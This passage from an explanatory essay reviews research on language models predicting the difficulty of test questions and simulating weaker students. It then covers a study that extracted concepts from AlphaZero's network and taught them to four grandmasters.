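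The paper's claim that models lack introspection is less convincing. It rests on the finding that models rated the questions they got wrong only slightly harder than the ones they got right. But the models were given the right answers and asked to rate the difficulty for students. They were never asked how they would do themselves, whereas in other tests of introspection researchers asked models about their own states.

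Newer results are more favourable. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, found that models judged the difficulty of medical questions better by picking the harder of two than by rating each one separately. A statistical method then turned the comparisons into a single ranking. The best combination of open-weight models, which also used signals from the models' own answers, reached a correlation of 0.447 with the real difficulties. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.443 just by rating each question.

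In the study by Li and colleagues, the highest correlation for medical questions was 0.39, on a larger set that included the same questions. GPT-5 reached it when the researchers averaged its estimates from several prompts. The best system in a 2024 competition reached only 0.25. Models are therefore improving at this, but a correlation below 0.5 still leaves many questions in the wrong order. These figures compare models' estimates with students' results, so it isn't clear how an experienced examiner would compare.

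### Imitating a weaker student

Researchers can also have a model take the test as many different students and count how often it gets each question right. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 631 mathematics questions from a national assessment of American schools. It simulated classes of 300 students at four skill levels, using the assessment's descriptions of what students at each level can do.

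Models' direct estimates of how many students would answer correctly barely correlated with the real results. The simulated classes did much better, with a combination of three models reaching correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. The researchers picked these three because they had done best on the same questions, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated.

Models that were worse at mathematics often simulated students better. Gemma-2-27b, which got 74 percent of the questions right on its own, reached a correlation of 0.78 for grade 12, while Qwen2.5-32B, which got 93 percent right, reached only 0.51. But even good simulations were poor at predicting which wrong answers students would choose. The most popular wrong answer was the same in the simulated and real classes for only about 31 to 47 percent of questions, compared with 20 to 25 percent for guessing. Teachers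 need to know which wrong answers students choose, because those answers show what the students misunderstand.

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils in the comparison group got 69 percent of the questions right. Six models told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old pupil who might make mistakes got between 96 and 99 percent right.

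Balog and Bakken then used a remedy much like Zhang's. In one version, a model read the text, noted at most four facts, and then answered from its notes alone. The difference between the models' average scores and the pupils' shrank from about 28 percentage points to between 3 and 13. However, the models often got different questions wrong than the pupils did. In the version with the closest average score, the correlation between which questions the model and the pupils found hard was 0.30, lower than the 0.41 that random guessing produced. Between two groups of real pupils, it was 0.90.

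A simulated pupil may also lose its misconception during a conversation. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied 130 conversations in which teachers practised on simulated children with specified misconceptions, such as a wrong method of subtraction. Each contained at least one departure from the child's profile. In the subtraction and science tasks, most departures showed too much knowledge or skill.

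Xu and colleagues then repeated some of the teachers' questions. GPT-5.3-chat, which had produced the original replies, went beyond the subtraction profile in 62 percent of trials when it received the question alone, and in 70 to 90 percent when it also had the conversation. More capable models generally kept to the profile better, but more reasoning didn't reliably help. The researchers chose questions on which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so these percentages don't show how often simulated children go beyond their profiles in general.

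More capable models did worse in the Norwegian study, perhaps because its instructions gave only the pupil's age. A stronger model may follow a precise account of what a child believes more closely without being better at predicting what children typically get wrong. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing such an account for every simulated learner but doesn't test the proposal. Even then, a simulation can be unconvincing in other ways. *StudentSim* (2026) cites research in which instructors found simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their language.

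A model that imitates a child badly might still teach one well, just as a good teacher may be a poor actor. To test this, researchers would have to measure what people learn, as a study of chess players did.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. It chooses moves but can't describe its reasons in words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero's network that people didn't have and teach them to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

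When AlphaZero considers a position, its network's activity is a long list of numbers, z. The program also searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for another list of numbers, v, that met this condition at each step of the preferred continuation:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. The list v picks out something in the activity that is at least as strong in the continuation AlphaZero chooses as in those it rejects. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists can meet this condition, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This sets many entries to zero and removes irrelevant detail. They treated each resulting list as a concept.

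To find which of these concepts were worth teaching, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the later one. They trained it on example positions for a concept, then checked whether it chose the later version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts. The researchers also dropped concepts that they could reconstruct just as accurately from the network's activity on human games as from its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

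The researchers could practise on a saved copy of AlphaZero that had not yet learned the idea, whereas a human expert has no earlier version of herself to practise on. They caution that what such a copy can learn may differ from what a person can.

Four grandmasters then took part, all among the strongest players in the world. They first chose a move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each concept. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

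| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, one of them by only a single puzzle, but with so few players and puzzles, how much they benefited is very uncertain. The new puzzles may also have been easier, or the players may have learned something about AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. The researchers checked for this when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, by also training it on unrelated positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters. On the other hand, the scores may understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

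In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where the opponent would drive it off with a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This detour left a weakness in the opponent's pawns. After studying the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained that it provoked the pawn's advance. The same player had solved none of the first four puzzles for that concept, but later solved two of four new ones. For another concept, valuing space over material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but missed it in a later one.

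AlphaZero supplied the network activity, the moves and the calculations, but no explanation. The researchers decided what would count as a concept, chose the examples and designed the lesson, and the grandmasters worked out for themselves why the moves were good. Trainee chick sexers had learned in a similar way. The lesson's success suggests that people can learn from a system that has no account of its own thinking, if others study the system and choose good examples. It is no evidence that AlphaZero can judge what a listener needs, because AlphaZero never had to do so.

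A second system can write the explanation. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) describes a method for extracting concepts from a chess program and using them to guide a language model that writes commentary. The concepts came from Stockfish 8, an older chess program, and the researchers left out others, such as the fork, because there were too few labelled examples. A beginner can follow this commentary more easily than a list of moves, but it can't draw on ideas that nobody has named, the kind Schut and colleagues were looking for.
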